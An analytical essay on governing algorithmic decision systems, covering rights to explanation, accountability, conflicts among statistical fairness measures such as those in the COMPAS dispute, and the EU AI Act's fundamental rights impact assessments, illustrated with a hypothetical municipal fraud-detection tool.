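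Vredenburgh's right matters less for diagnosis than for deciding who gets treatment. A patient cannot change her behaviour to satisfy the rule that separates tumours from harmless lumps, and she can challenge the result by asking for a biopsy. But if the hospital uses the same system to allocate 20 places on a treatment programme, a patient who misses out has reason to ask what the rule was, whether it was a good one, and whether the hospital applied it correctly to her. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque system that distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, if they have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She allows more abstract explanations where a system distributes benefits.

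In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people have a general right to explanations in most cases, including for particular bureaucratic decisions. Even if they are right, an institution may have strong reasons to explain itself, and those reasons would come from what people can do with the explanation.

So the instrumental relation fits transparency best. Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, but her argument still supports this because she defends explanation as a necessary means to self-advocacy. A claimant who could correct every mistake equally well without an explanation would lose little by not having one.

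### Who must answer, and to whom

Transparency is also different from accountability, although companies often use the words interchangeably. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A city that publishes its tool's code has been transparent, but it is accountable only if some forum can ask why it stopped a family's money and act on the answer. Consulting residents before the launch isn't accountability either, since on this definition the actor answers for conduct that has already happened.

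Computers make this relationship harder to set up. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers, all of which could arise with the fraud tool. Many hands shape the result, so the vendor, the water company that supplied the data and the official who stopped the payment can each blame the others. The vendor may call the error a bug and treat bugs as nobody's fault. The official may also blame the computer. Software companies often claim ownership of their products while their contracts exclude liability for harm those products do.

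Bovens describes how forums assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome (the problem of "many hands"). They may hold the organisation responsible as a single body, make its head answer for everyone, or judge each individual by what he or she contributed. He considers the last the fairest way to assign blame. But an evicted family can hardly work out which engineer made which choice, so it helps them more if the city must answer for the whole system, including the parts it bought.

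A forum also needs a standard for judging the answer. In 2018 Reuben Binns drew on public reason, the idea that people who hold power over others should justify it on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, despite their different moral and religious views. "The model is 80% accurate" is not enough by this standard, because a claimant may accept the figure and still deny that a statistical pattern is a good enough reason to stop her payments. To answer her, the city would need to defend both its evidence and its purpose in using it. Binns's proposal restricts the reasons a city may give, but it doesn't always settle the dispute, because reasonable people may still disagree about the result.

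### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that the facts an impact assessment might offer to settle such disputes depend partly on the assessment itself. They distinguish harms, which people suffer in their own particular circumstances, from impacts, the standard measures that organisations use to stand for harms. An environmental assessment may estimate how much more polluted a river will be with a factory than without it, but it doesn't usually measure the illnesses that follow, or the loss to a family that used to swim there.

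Which harms an assessment counts as impacts depends on who takes part in it. To connect a toxin in groundwater with a child's difficulties at school, a chemist has to trace the toxin, a doctor has to say what it does to the body, and a psychologist has to say how it affects learning. If the team has only a chemist, the report will give only the toxin's concentrations. The same could happen with the fraud tool. Engineers might count 400 honest households flagged each month. A debt adviser would know how many of them borrow at high interest to cover the rent, and a claimant might mention something nobody else would have thought to measure, that her landlord now refuses to let to anyone on housing benefit.

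Metcalf and colleagues stress that "constructed" does not mean unreal. A family that loses its home has lost it whether or not anyone records the loss. Part of their argument is therefore about evidence, since a wider range of participants will find more of the effects. Someone who judges AI only by its effects can accept that part. But evidence alone does not determine how far an assessor should follow a chain of consequences, or whether the city's account should include a landlord's prejudice. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues describe defining an impact as an ethical choice that puts some people's concerns ahead of others'.

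An organisation that makes this choice alone judges its own conduct. Metcalf and colleagues find this weakness in privacy assessments, where an agency often assesses its own system and then declares the assessment adequate. *A relationship and not a thing* proposes that a government agency act as the forum, with the power to require public consultation and changes to the system. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, goes further, arguing that members of the public need standing in court to contest both the organisation's documents and the forum's judgement.

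Much of the value of accountability still lies in its effects. Bovens gives three main reasons for it: voters can control officials, officials find it harder to abuse their power, and governments learn from mistakes. The last reason is entirely about effects, and the other two are partly about them. But an assessor who tried to justify accountability only by its effects would first have to decide which effects count, and the people affected could reasonably ask who gave her the authority to decide. She cannot answer them by pointing to the results of her own assessment.

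The case of the family that lost its home is a simpler example of the same point. Suppose the city has corrected the tool, rehoused the family and paid full compensation, and nobody has anything left to learn. The family can still ask why it happened and expect a truthful answer from someone obliged to give one. Bovens mentions that public hearings can bring relief to victims, but a staged hearing with a false explanation might bring the same relief, and the family would have been cheated. The independent relation fits accountability best, because the city owes an answer to the people it has power over, even when giving one improves nothing. Evidence about effects can still help the city decide how to answer. If full hearings would delay the next 400 appeals by a month, a phone call from an official with the power to restart payments may serve claimants better.

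## Mathematical results on criteria that conflict

An assessor may find that no system can avoid every kind of unfairness they have decided to look for. In 2016 a news organisation and a software company tested the same risk score for racial bias, used different measures, and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers soon proved that a tool can rarely pass both tests. Later results concern conflicts between measures of fairness and the welfare of the people those measures are supposed to protect.

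### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and gives a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4 as "higher risk" and gives these counts:

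| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. This share is the false positive rate (FPR). Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk, which is the false negative rate (FNR). ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

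Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled higher risk who later reoffended. This was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the label meant roughly the same for both groups. Both sides' arithmetic was correct.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the three rates depend on one another. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p*, the base rate, will reoffend. The tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of people the tool wrongly flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives

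FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. In group A, the tool correctly flags 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend. It makes two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so it also flags 233 of the 500 who will not reoffend, or 47%. In group B, it correctly flags 140 of 200 and wrongly flags 93 of the other 800, or 12%. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

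A court that wants equal false positive rates has to give up one of the other equalities:

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at the start | 350 | 233 | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| Group B at the start | 140 | 93 | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| A, after dropping three in four flags at random | 88 | 58 | 60% | 82% | 12% |
| A, with a more accurate tool | 350 | 58 | 86% | 30% | 12% |
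| B, with a less accurate tool | 140 | 373 | 27% | 30% | 47% |

Dropping flags at random keeps the PPV equal, but the tool then misses 412 of the 500 people in group A who will reoffend. A more accurate tool for group A would be welcome, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because a flag would then be right 86% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, and a judge would have reason to take it more seriously for group A. Making the tool worse for group B equalises the errors without reducing them for group A.

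In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same PPV (59%) and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ. If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, a higher-risk label would have been right about 70% of the time for them and 59% for white defendants. Some people would gladly accept that gap to eliminate the gaps in error rates.

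The identity shows that some imbalance was unavoidable at an equal PPV, but COMPAS could still be biased, because a tool can add more imbalance of its own. The base rates may also be wrong, because they count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's recorded base rate will be too high compared with the other's.

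### The theorem for scores

Many systems give a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for such scores. They consider three conditions:

1. *Calibration within groups.* A score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of reoffending in both groups.
2. *Balance for the negative class.* People who will not reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
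3. *Balance for the positive class.* People who will reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

A short calculation shows why. Let *y* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *x* the average score of those who will not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With the base rates from the example, *x* must equal 1 − *y* in group A and (1 − *y*)/4 in group B. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

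Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the case is close to one of the two exceptions, so asking for near-equality does not avoid the problem. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a court that replaced COMPAS with experienced officials who estimated the risk themselves would face the same conflict.

### Extensions and attempted escapes

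*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes a further conflict between statistical parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and equalised odds, which requires both error rates to match across groups. When base rates differ, the tool can satisfy both only by choosing people at random, because the group with a higher share of reoffenders will be flagged more often unless the tool flags reoffenders and other people equally often.

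*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that if base rates differ, removing information about group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing useful for prediction. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) derives further limits for the ratio between two groups' error rates, whereas most work uses the difference. The choice matters to an assessor because error rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do 45% and 44%, but one group faces double the risk only in the first pair.

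Equal base rates remove the conflict, so developers may try to equalise them in the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The groups then appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures. But the resampling had not changed how employers behaved, and data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

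Equalising the actual base rates is a better aim, though it usually takes a long time. If a city's job programme reduces reoffending in group A from 50% to 20%, a tool can in principle have the same PPV and error rates in both groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites several models in which decisions change the population that later decisions apply to.

### When a fairness constraint leaves people worse off

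These theorems compare fairness measures with one another. They don't show whether meeting a measure helps anybody, which is what someone who judges AI by its effects wants to know.

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) define a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a favourable decision, such as a loan. They study a classifier that separates approvals from refusals with a straight boundary, and add a constraint that limits how strongly group membership is associated with a person's position relative to that boundary. They prove that tightening the constraint can reduce the welfare of both groups and make the classifier less accurate. To illustrate with invented numbers, a lender that approved 30% of men and 20% of women might end up approving 28% and 19%, which narrows the gap from 10 percentage points to 9.

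The result shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Hu and Chen found examples in a standard dataset when they compared men with women. Because the result concerns groups, some individuals may gain even when both groups lose. A more serious limitation is that it assumes every approval is a benefit. A loan that someone cannot repay may leave her worse off than a refusal.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, which may differ by group. In the simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects a profit only when that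 chance is above 80%.

A bank that cares only about profit will refuse people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their credit scores on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group can help by reaching these people, but it does harm if it extends lending to people below 67%. Among 100 borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, 60 gain 75 points and 40 lose 150, an average loss of 15 points.

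Liu and colleagues prove that two common lending rules can each raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average credit score. Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group, and equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Their simulation used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered the average.

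Profit-seeking alone never lowers a group's average score in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that any loan worth making for the bank is also good for the borrower. That assumption would not hold for a lender that profits from late fees. The model also covers only one round of lending, uses credit scores as a measure of well-being and, in its basic form, treats a refusal as harmless. The fairness rules help in more cases if a bank underestimates how creditworthy the disadvantaged group is, as banks may well do. Liu and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the bank raises the group's average score directly, within a limit on lost profit, but this requires a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

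### Policies that a whole class of decision-makers would reject

Some researchers define fairness by asking what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. Under *counterfactual fairness*, a college must give an applicant the same chance of admission she would have had if her race had been different, even if that would also have changed her schooling and test scores.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, modelled a college that sees only race and test scores, and proved that counterfactual fairness would force it to admit everyone with the same probability. If the applicant with the best chance of admission had been of a different race, she might have had any test score. Her chance must therefore equal an average of the chances of people in the other group across all those scores. None of them has a better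 chance than she does, so the average can match hers only if they all have the same chance as her. Applying the rule to the remaining applicants then gives them that chance too.

They also prove a more general result for several causal definitions, and a similar one for ordinary equalised odds. For almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies the definition is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer another policy with no more places. In the college example, these decision-makers all want more graduates and differ only in how much they also value diversity. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, some alternative policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse student body.

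The proof assumes that the decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group and on which applicants are worth admitting. It also excludes populations in which many applicants have exactly the same value to the college. The result applies only partly to the definition that requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that a policy can sometimes meet this definition without being dominated. The lottery result also has exceptions. For example, if a change of race would shift every applicant's test score by the same amount, the college could use two cutoffs that differ by that amount.

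The applicants are not the decision-makers in this theorem, and some of them have no reason to prefer the "better" policy. A student with a low score, for example, loses a place that she would have won in the lottery. Someone who thinks the college owes each applicant a decision not influenced by race could also accept that fewer students will graduate if the college meets that duty. The theorem can be used to work out how many fewer, but it cannot show that the duty doesn't exist.

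### Choosing which measure gives way

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict they proved. Their theorem still helps an assessor by ruling out a demand that no tool or official could meet. It also means a developer cannot defend a system simply by naming one fairness measure it passes, since a critic can usually name another it fails.

One way to choose between conflicting criteria is to consider how each kind of error affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. It puts calibration first for a score that a doctor interprets using one cutoff for everyone. Chouldechova calculates that if every defendant rated higher-risk got 12 months in jail and everyone else got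 none, the error rates in Broward County would give Black defendants who did not reoffend about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and in those cases a false positive may benefit the person.

The city faces the same choice with its fraud tool. As long as a flag stops a family's rent money, the city has a strong reason to equalise the share of honest families it flags in each district, even if flags are then right more often in one district than another. If a flag only led to a visit from a debt adviser, missing families in trouble would be the more serious mistake. A councillor who cares about equal standing might still object if nearly all the visits were in the north. She can use the identity to work out how much accuracy or equality the city would have to give up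 elsewhere to prevent that, but to decide whether it should, she needs a view about what the city owes its residents.

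## What the EU AI Act protects and how it assesses impact

In the EU, a councillor can look to the law, including the AI Act, to learn what the city owes its residents. A statute is limited evidence of why a criterion matters, since legislators may vote for the same article for opposite reasons. It is better evidence of which losses they would accept in return for benefits and which they would not. In the AI Act, legislators promised to protect fundamental rights but relied mostly on methods that regulators had developed for lifts, toys and medical devices.

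### Protecting rights with product safety law

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) starts from Article 1 of the EU AI Act, which calls for "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", meaning the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The article adds democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and also aims to promote innovation and the uptake of AI. People who judge AI by its effects and people who think rights hold whatever the effects could both support every item on this list.

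The rest of the Act mostly follows product safety law. A company that wants to sell a lift in the EU has to identify its hazards, reduce them, document the work, show that the lift meets the legal requirements and attach a CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can order unsafe lifts off the market. The provider of a high-risk AI system has to take much the same steps. If it follows technical standards the EU has officially recognised, the authorities presume it complies with the duties those standards cover. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own system.

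The EU has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights, but it can harmonise the rules for selling goods and services across its member states. The Act rests mainly on that power, so its use of product rules doesn't show that legislators saw a breach of rights as a kind of product defect.

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. This is close to the risk analysts' definition that Hansson describes, but the Act doesn't require multiplying the two. The Act also doesn't define "harm", so the definition of risk alone doesn't settle whether an official harms a claimant by reading her bank records if nothing further happens. According to the fifth recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, harm to rights and public interests may be "material or immaterial". An assessor can therefore count the intrusion itself as a harm, but she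 must decide for herself what makes it severe.

### Practices the Act bans outright

Some uses of AI never reach the stage of assessment. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine prohibited practices:

1. harmful manipulation and deception
2. harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
3. social scoring
4. predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
5. scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
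6. recognising emotions at work and in education
7. sorting people by their biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
8. real-time biometric identification by police in public places
9. generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. Legislators added the ninth in 2026, with effect from December.

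These bans differ in whether they depend on harm, which bears on their grounds. Article 5 prohibits manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so an assessor needs evidence about effects before she can say that a system is illegal. The ban on scraping faces has no such condition, so a company that scrapes millions of holiday photographs to build a database of faces breaks the law even if nobody in the photographs is ever worse off.

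A flat ban may still have been adopted because of its expected effects, just as a city might ban reading bank records because leaks are hard to predict. In the recitals, the EU objects to emotion recognition partly because it is unreliable and may lead to discrimination, problems that better technology might one day fix. But the EU also describes the prohibited practices generally as contrary to its values, including human dignity and equality, and better technology would not remove that objection.

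The eighth ban would probably apply to the police at the stadium gate. Its exceptions cover searches for missing people and for victims of certain crimes, specific and imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes. Looking for thirty fans with a court ban doesn't fit these exceptions unless the police can point to a specific threat. The police could not justify the scan by showing that it finds 27 of the 30, or that it costs less than checking identity cards. Legislators have done most of the balancing in advance and left the courts to apply the proportionality test only within the exceptions.

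### High-risk systems and acceptable risk

The Act allows high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed under one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. The city's fraud tool very likely qualifies, since it stops people's payments. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people, as the fraud tool does.

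Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The vendor of the fraud tool would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must first try to remove a risk through design. If that isn't feasible, it adds controls, and it gives the city the information and training it needs. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable".

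The Act sets no acceptable number of wrongly stopped payments and no rule for finding one. Philosophers' competing theories of acceptable risk would lead to different answers. A vendor that minimises expected harm could accept 400 wrongly stopped payments a month if staff working by hand used to stop 450, but a vendor that caps the risk to any one family might not. Under Article 9, the vendor makes the first judgement, although an authority can challenge it later.

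The article also covers only those risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The vendor can make the tool more accurate, but it has little say in whether a city should search its residents' water records for signs of fraud, so that question goes unaddressed unless the city, as deployer, takes it up.

### What became of the seven requirements of 2019

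Before it proposed the Act, the European Commission asked a group of 52 experts for ethical guidelines. In 2019 they published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, derived from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Their draft had also included beneficence, which they dropped from the final version. The Act's recitals list all seven requirements as non-binding guidance, and most of them have a counterpart among the duties for high-risk systems.

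| Requirement in 2019 | Main counterpart in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of data; privacy stays mostly with the GDPR |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers; explanations for people affected by certain decisions |
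| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must examine their data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Logs, technical documentation and quality management |

The requirement about what AI does for society as a whole has the weakest counterpart in the Act. Fourie found that a provider has to show that it has reduced risks, but not that anyone benefits. A useless system can therefore comply as easily as a useful one.

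The other requirements became narrower when legislators turned them into technical duties. An egalitarian like Anderson would ask whether the fraud tool makes some residents prove their honesty repeatedly, but a provider can meet much of its fairness duty by checking whether foreign names are over-represented among the fraud cases in its training data. That check is useful, and an authority can verify it. However, the data may accurately represent a city that has always investigated foreigners more.

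The Act does more to protect transparency. If a decision based on a listed system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can then use the explanation to challenge a mistake, which Vredenburgh thinks is the purpose of explanations.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

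Article 27 contains the Act's closest equivalent to an assessment of effects on people's lives. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) analyses it clause by clause. The duty applies to public bodies, and to private firms that provide public services, when they deploy a listed high-risk system outside critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't cover a private employer that uses AI to decide whom to dismiss, although losing a job usually does more damage than being refused a loan. This scope makes more sense if rights are mainly claims against the state, but that doesn't explain why the duty covers banks and insurers.

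The assessment has six elements. For its fraud tool, the city would have to describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system, including the checks and the stopped payments;
2. how long and how often it will use it, such as 500 checks every month;
3. the categories of people the system is likely to affect, such as claimants and their children;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, such as honest families falling behind with the rent;
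5. how staff will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

The city must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool, update the information when it changes, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it doesn't have to ask the authority for permission. If the city reports that 400 honest families a month will lose their rent money, and gives the number of a complaints line, it has covered much of what Article 27 requires for that risk. The article sets no limit on acceptable harm. Other laws might still stop the city from using the tool, as a Dutch court stopped SyRI.

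The six elements also leave out a duty to consult the people affected, which appears only as a suggestion in Recital 96, and a proportionality test. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment to cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, but Article 27 doesn't require the city to consider whether it could catch as much fraud by less harmful means. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the two assessments in one form, covers necessity and proportionality in the data protection half. The half on fundamental rights consists of a questionnaire and tables for rating risks. A city that has to do both assessments will probably consider proportionality, but mainly for its use of data and not for stopping people's rent money.

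Deployers will have to comply from 2 December 2027, a date the EU pushed back from August 2026. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, which opened the draft form to comments until 15 January 2027. The form follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a draft notice explaining who has to do the assessment and when. The Commission is also recruiting deployers to test the form on their own systems, and plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

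Deployers seem to need help assessing risks to rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* summarises interviews with providers, deployers and experts, and concludes that many people who work with high-risk AI don't know how to assess these risks systematically. A standard form could help them begin, but it could also encourage them to do nothing beyond filling it in. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist.

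### Rating one right at a time

Article 27 doesn't explain how to tell a serious risk from a slight one. Mantelero has developed a method for this, and his May 2026 note adapts it for researchers who apply for EU funding. The note is advice, not official guidance, but reviewers who follow it will ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the number of people at risk. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it.

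Imagine that a university applies for an EU grant to develop the city's fraud tool, and that the city plans to stop payments during checks. The team begins with the right to social and housing assistance. It rates the probability of harm as high, because 400 of the 500 households flagged each month are honest. Exposure is also high, because those 400 are most of the people flagged. The harm is serious, and arrears and evictions are hard to reverse, so both parts of severity are high too. The team then does the same for other rights, with these invented results:

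| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and housing assistance | High | High | High |
| Protection of personal data | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Effective remedy | Low | Low | Low |

The team now looks for ways to reduce each risk and rates the affected right again. If the city kept paying claimants until an officer found evidence of fraud, a wrong flag would cause an honest family little more than some worry and paperwork, and the rating for social and housing assistance should fall. Encrypting the bank records would reduce the risk to personal data, but on its own it would leave the assistance rating high.

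Mantelero does not let the team combine the four ratings into one. If the team scored them from 1 for low to 4 for very high, the average would be 2, and it could report a medium risk. Encrypting the records would reduce the average to 1.75, although just as many families would lose their rent money. It would be even easier to add six rights that the tool hardly affects, such as the freedom of the arts, which would reduce the original average to 1.4. The annex to the note gives examples for 35 articles of the Charter, so the team would have many rights to choose from.

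An assessor could address these technical problems with averages in other ways, for example by fixing the list of rights and giving assistance more weight. The deeper reason to avoid averages is the view that people are owed each right separately. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán et al., 2025), a guide for the Catalan data protection authority, reflects this view by requiring assessors to consider rights individually and not offset one impact against another. If a system has a small impact on data protection and a large one on freedom of expression, the guide does not allow assessors to call its overall impact medium. An average would imply that good data protection makes up for silencing people. Canada's questionnaire, which produces a single total, better fits the view that impacts on different rights can offset each other.

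Article 9 of the Act is hard to reconcile with this position because it requires the provider to judge the overall residual risk as well as the risk from each hazard. A provider could read this as requiring the risks to be tolerable both for each right separately and in combination. That reading would respect the ban on offsetting, but the text doesn't require it.

The method assesses each right separately, but it does allow some adding up within a right, because it considers how many people a harm could reach. If only ten honest families a month lost their rent money, exposure would be lower and the rating might fall, although each of the ten would be as badly off as before. A contractualist would object that a family's complaint is no weaker when few others share it. The rating also depends on which population the team measures exposure against. The 400 families are 80% of the households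 flagged in a month but only 2% of all households on benefit, so a team that chose the second figure could rate exposure as low.

The team also has to weigh rights against each other and against the public interest. To test for discrimination, it may need data on ethnicity, which reduces the risk of discrimination but increases the risk to privacy. Rating each right separately shows this conflict but doesn't resolve it. Mantelero and colleagues accept that assessors also need a balancing test. In their example, AI video surveillance may be proportionate in a high-crime area, despite its impact on privacy and freedom of assembly, but inappropriate in other areas. Because assessors don't average impacts across rights, a small impact on one right can't excuse a large impact on another, but a strong enough public interest still may.

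In October 2026, the Catalan authority published a free desktop program based on the same approach, which Rijo (2026) describes in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. An organisation describes its system, selects the affected rights and gives four ratings for each. It then enters measures to reduce the risks, and the program recalculates the remaining risk. The program differs from the note mainly in having a fixed sequence of forms and producing a finished report. Mantelero led the group behind the Catalan model, so its agreement with the note is not independent support for the method.

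APDCAT, the Catalan authority, presents its model as the first in Europe to be applied to specific cases. The four cases show that organisations can complete the assessment. Finding out whether it protects anyone's rights would require comparing what happened to people with and without it. The software makes it easy to forget the 2025 guide's warning that a FRIA is a task for experts, not laypeople. The authority points out that the results depend on what the organisation enters. A city that sincerely believes its mistaken flags do little harm will therefore get a low rating.

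### Whether a right can be managed like a hazard

Several legal scholars doubt that product safety methods are suited to protecting fundamental rights. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that the Act's two halves, product safety and the protection of rights, fit together badly. Karen Yeung has asked whether a provider can manage risks to rights alongside risks to health and safety under Article 9.

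The case for doubt starts with the fact that an AI system can violate people's rights while working exactly as its designers intended, whereas a lift that hurts people has usually failed in some way, so engineers can look for the fault. Mantelero and colleagues point out that a system that works properly may still affect rights differently depending on where people use it. They consider safety problems relatively easy for regulators, who have standards, certificates and audits for them, but they consider rights problems much more complex.

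It is also unclear what residual risk to a right would be acceptable. A manufacturer can defend a kettle that scalds one user in a million, because no kettle is free of risk and people want hot water. But an employer who rejects one applicant in a thousand because of her race cannot defend himself by citing the low rate, which may reduce the expected number of victims but does not justify discriminating against any of them.

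In 2024 Carsten Orwat and colleagues raised a related objection about who makes the value judgments behind a risk assessment. Before a risk to human dignity or fairness can be measured, somebody has to decide what dignity or fairness means in that setting, how to measure it, and how much loss is tolerable. These are moral and political choices, but the Act leaves them partly to providers and to the unelected bodies that write technical standards. Orwat and colleagues therefore want further political and scientific debate about them. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS supports their point. An engineering committee that wrote equal false positive rates into a standard would have settled that dispute in ProPublica's favour for the whole EU.

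Marion Ho-Dac has similar worries, but she argued in 2023 that standards have to take fundamental rights into account if they are to reduce the risks of high-risk AI, since many of those risks are to rights. Engineers would still make moral choices if standards left rights out, because they would still decide how accurate a system must be and for whom. She accepts that critics have valid complaints about how European standards are made, and thinks the process has to address them.

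Defenders of the risk approach can add that anyone assessing a system in advance deals with probabilities. The city doesn't know which families its tool will wrongly flag, so it can only estimate how many and how badly they will fare. Human rights law itself often requires the state to protect people from dangers that may never materialise. The police also need a way to decide which of fifty possible problems to investigate first.

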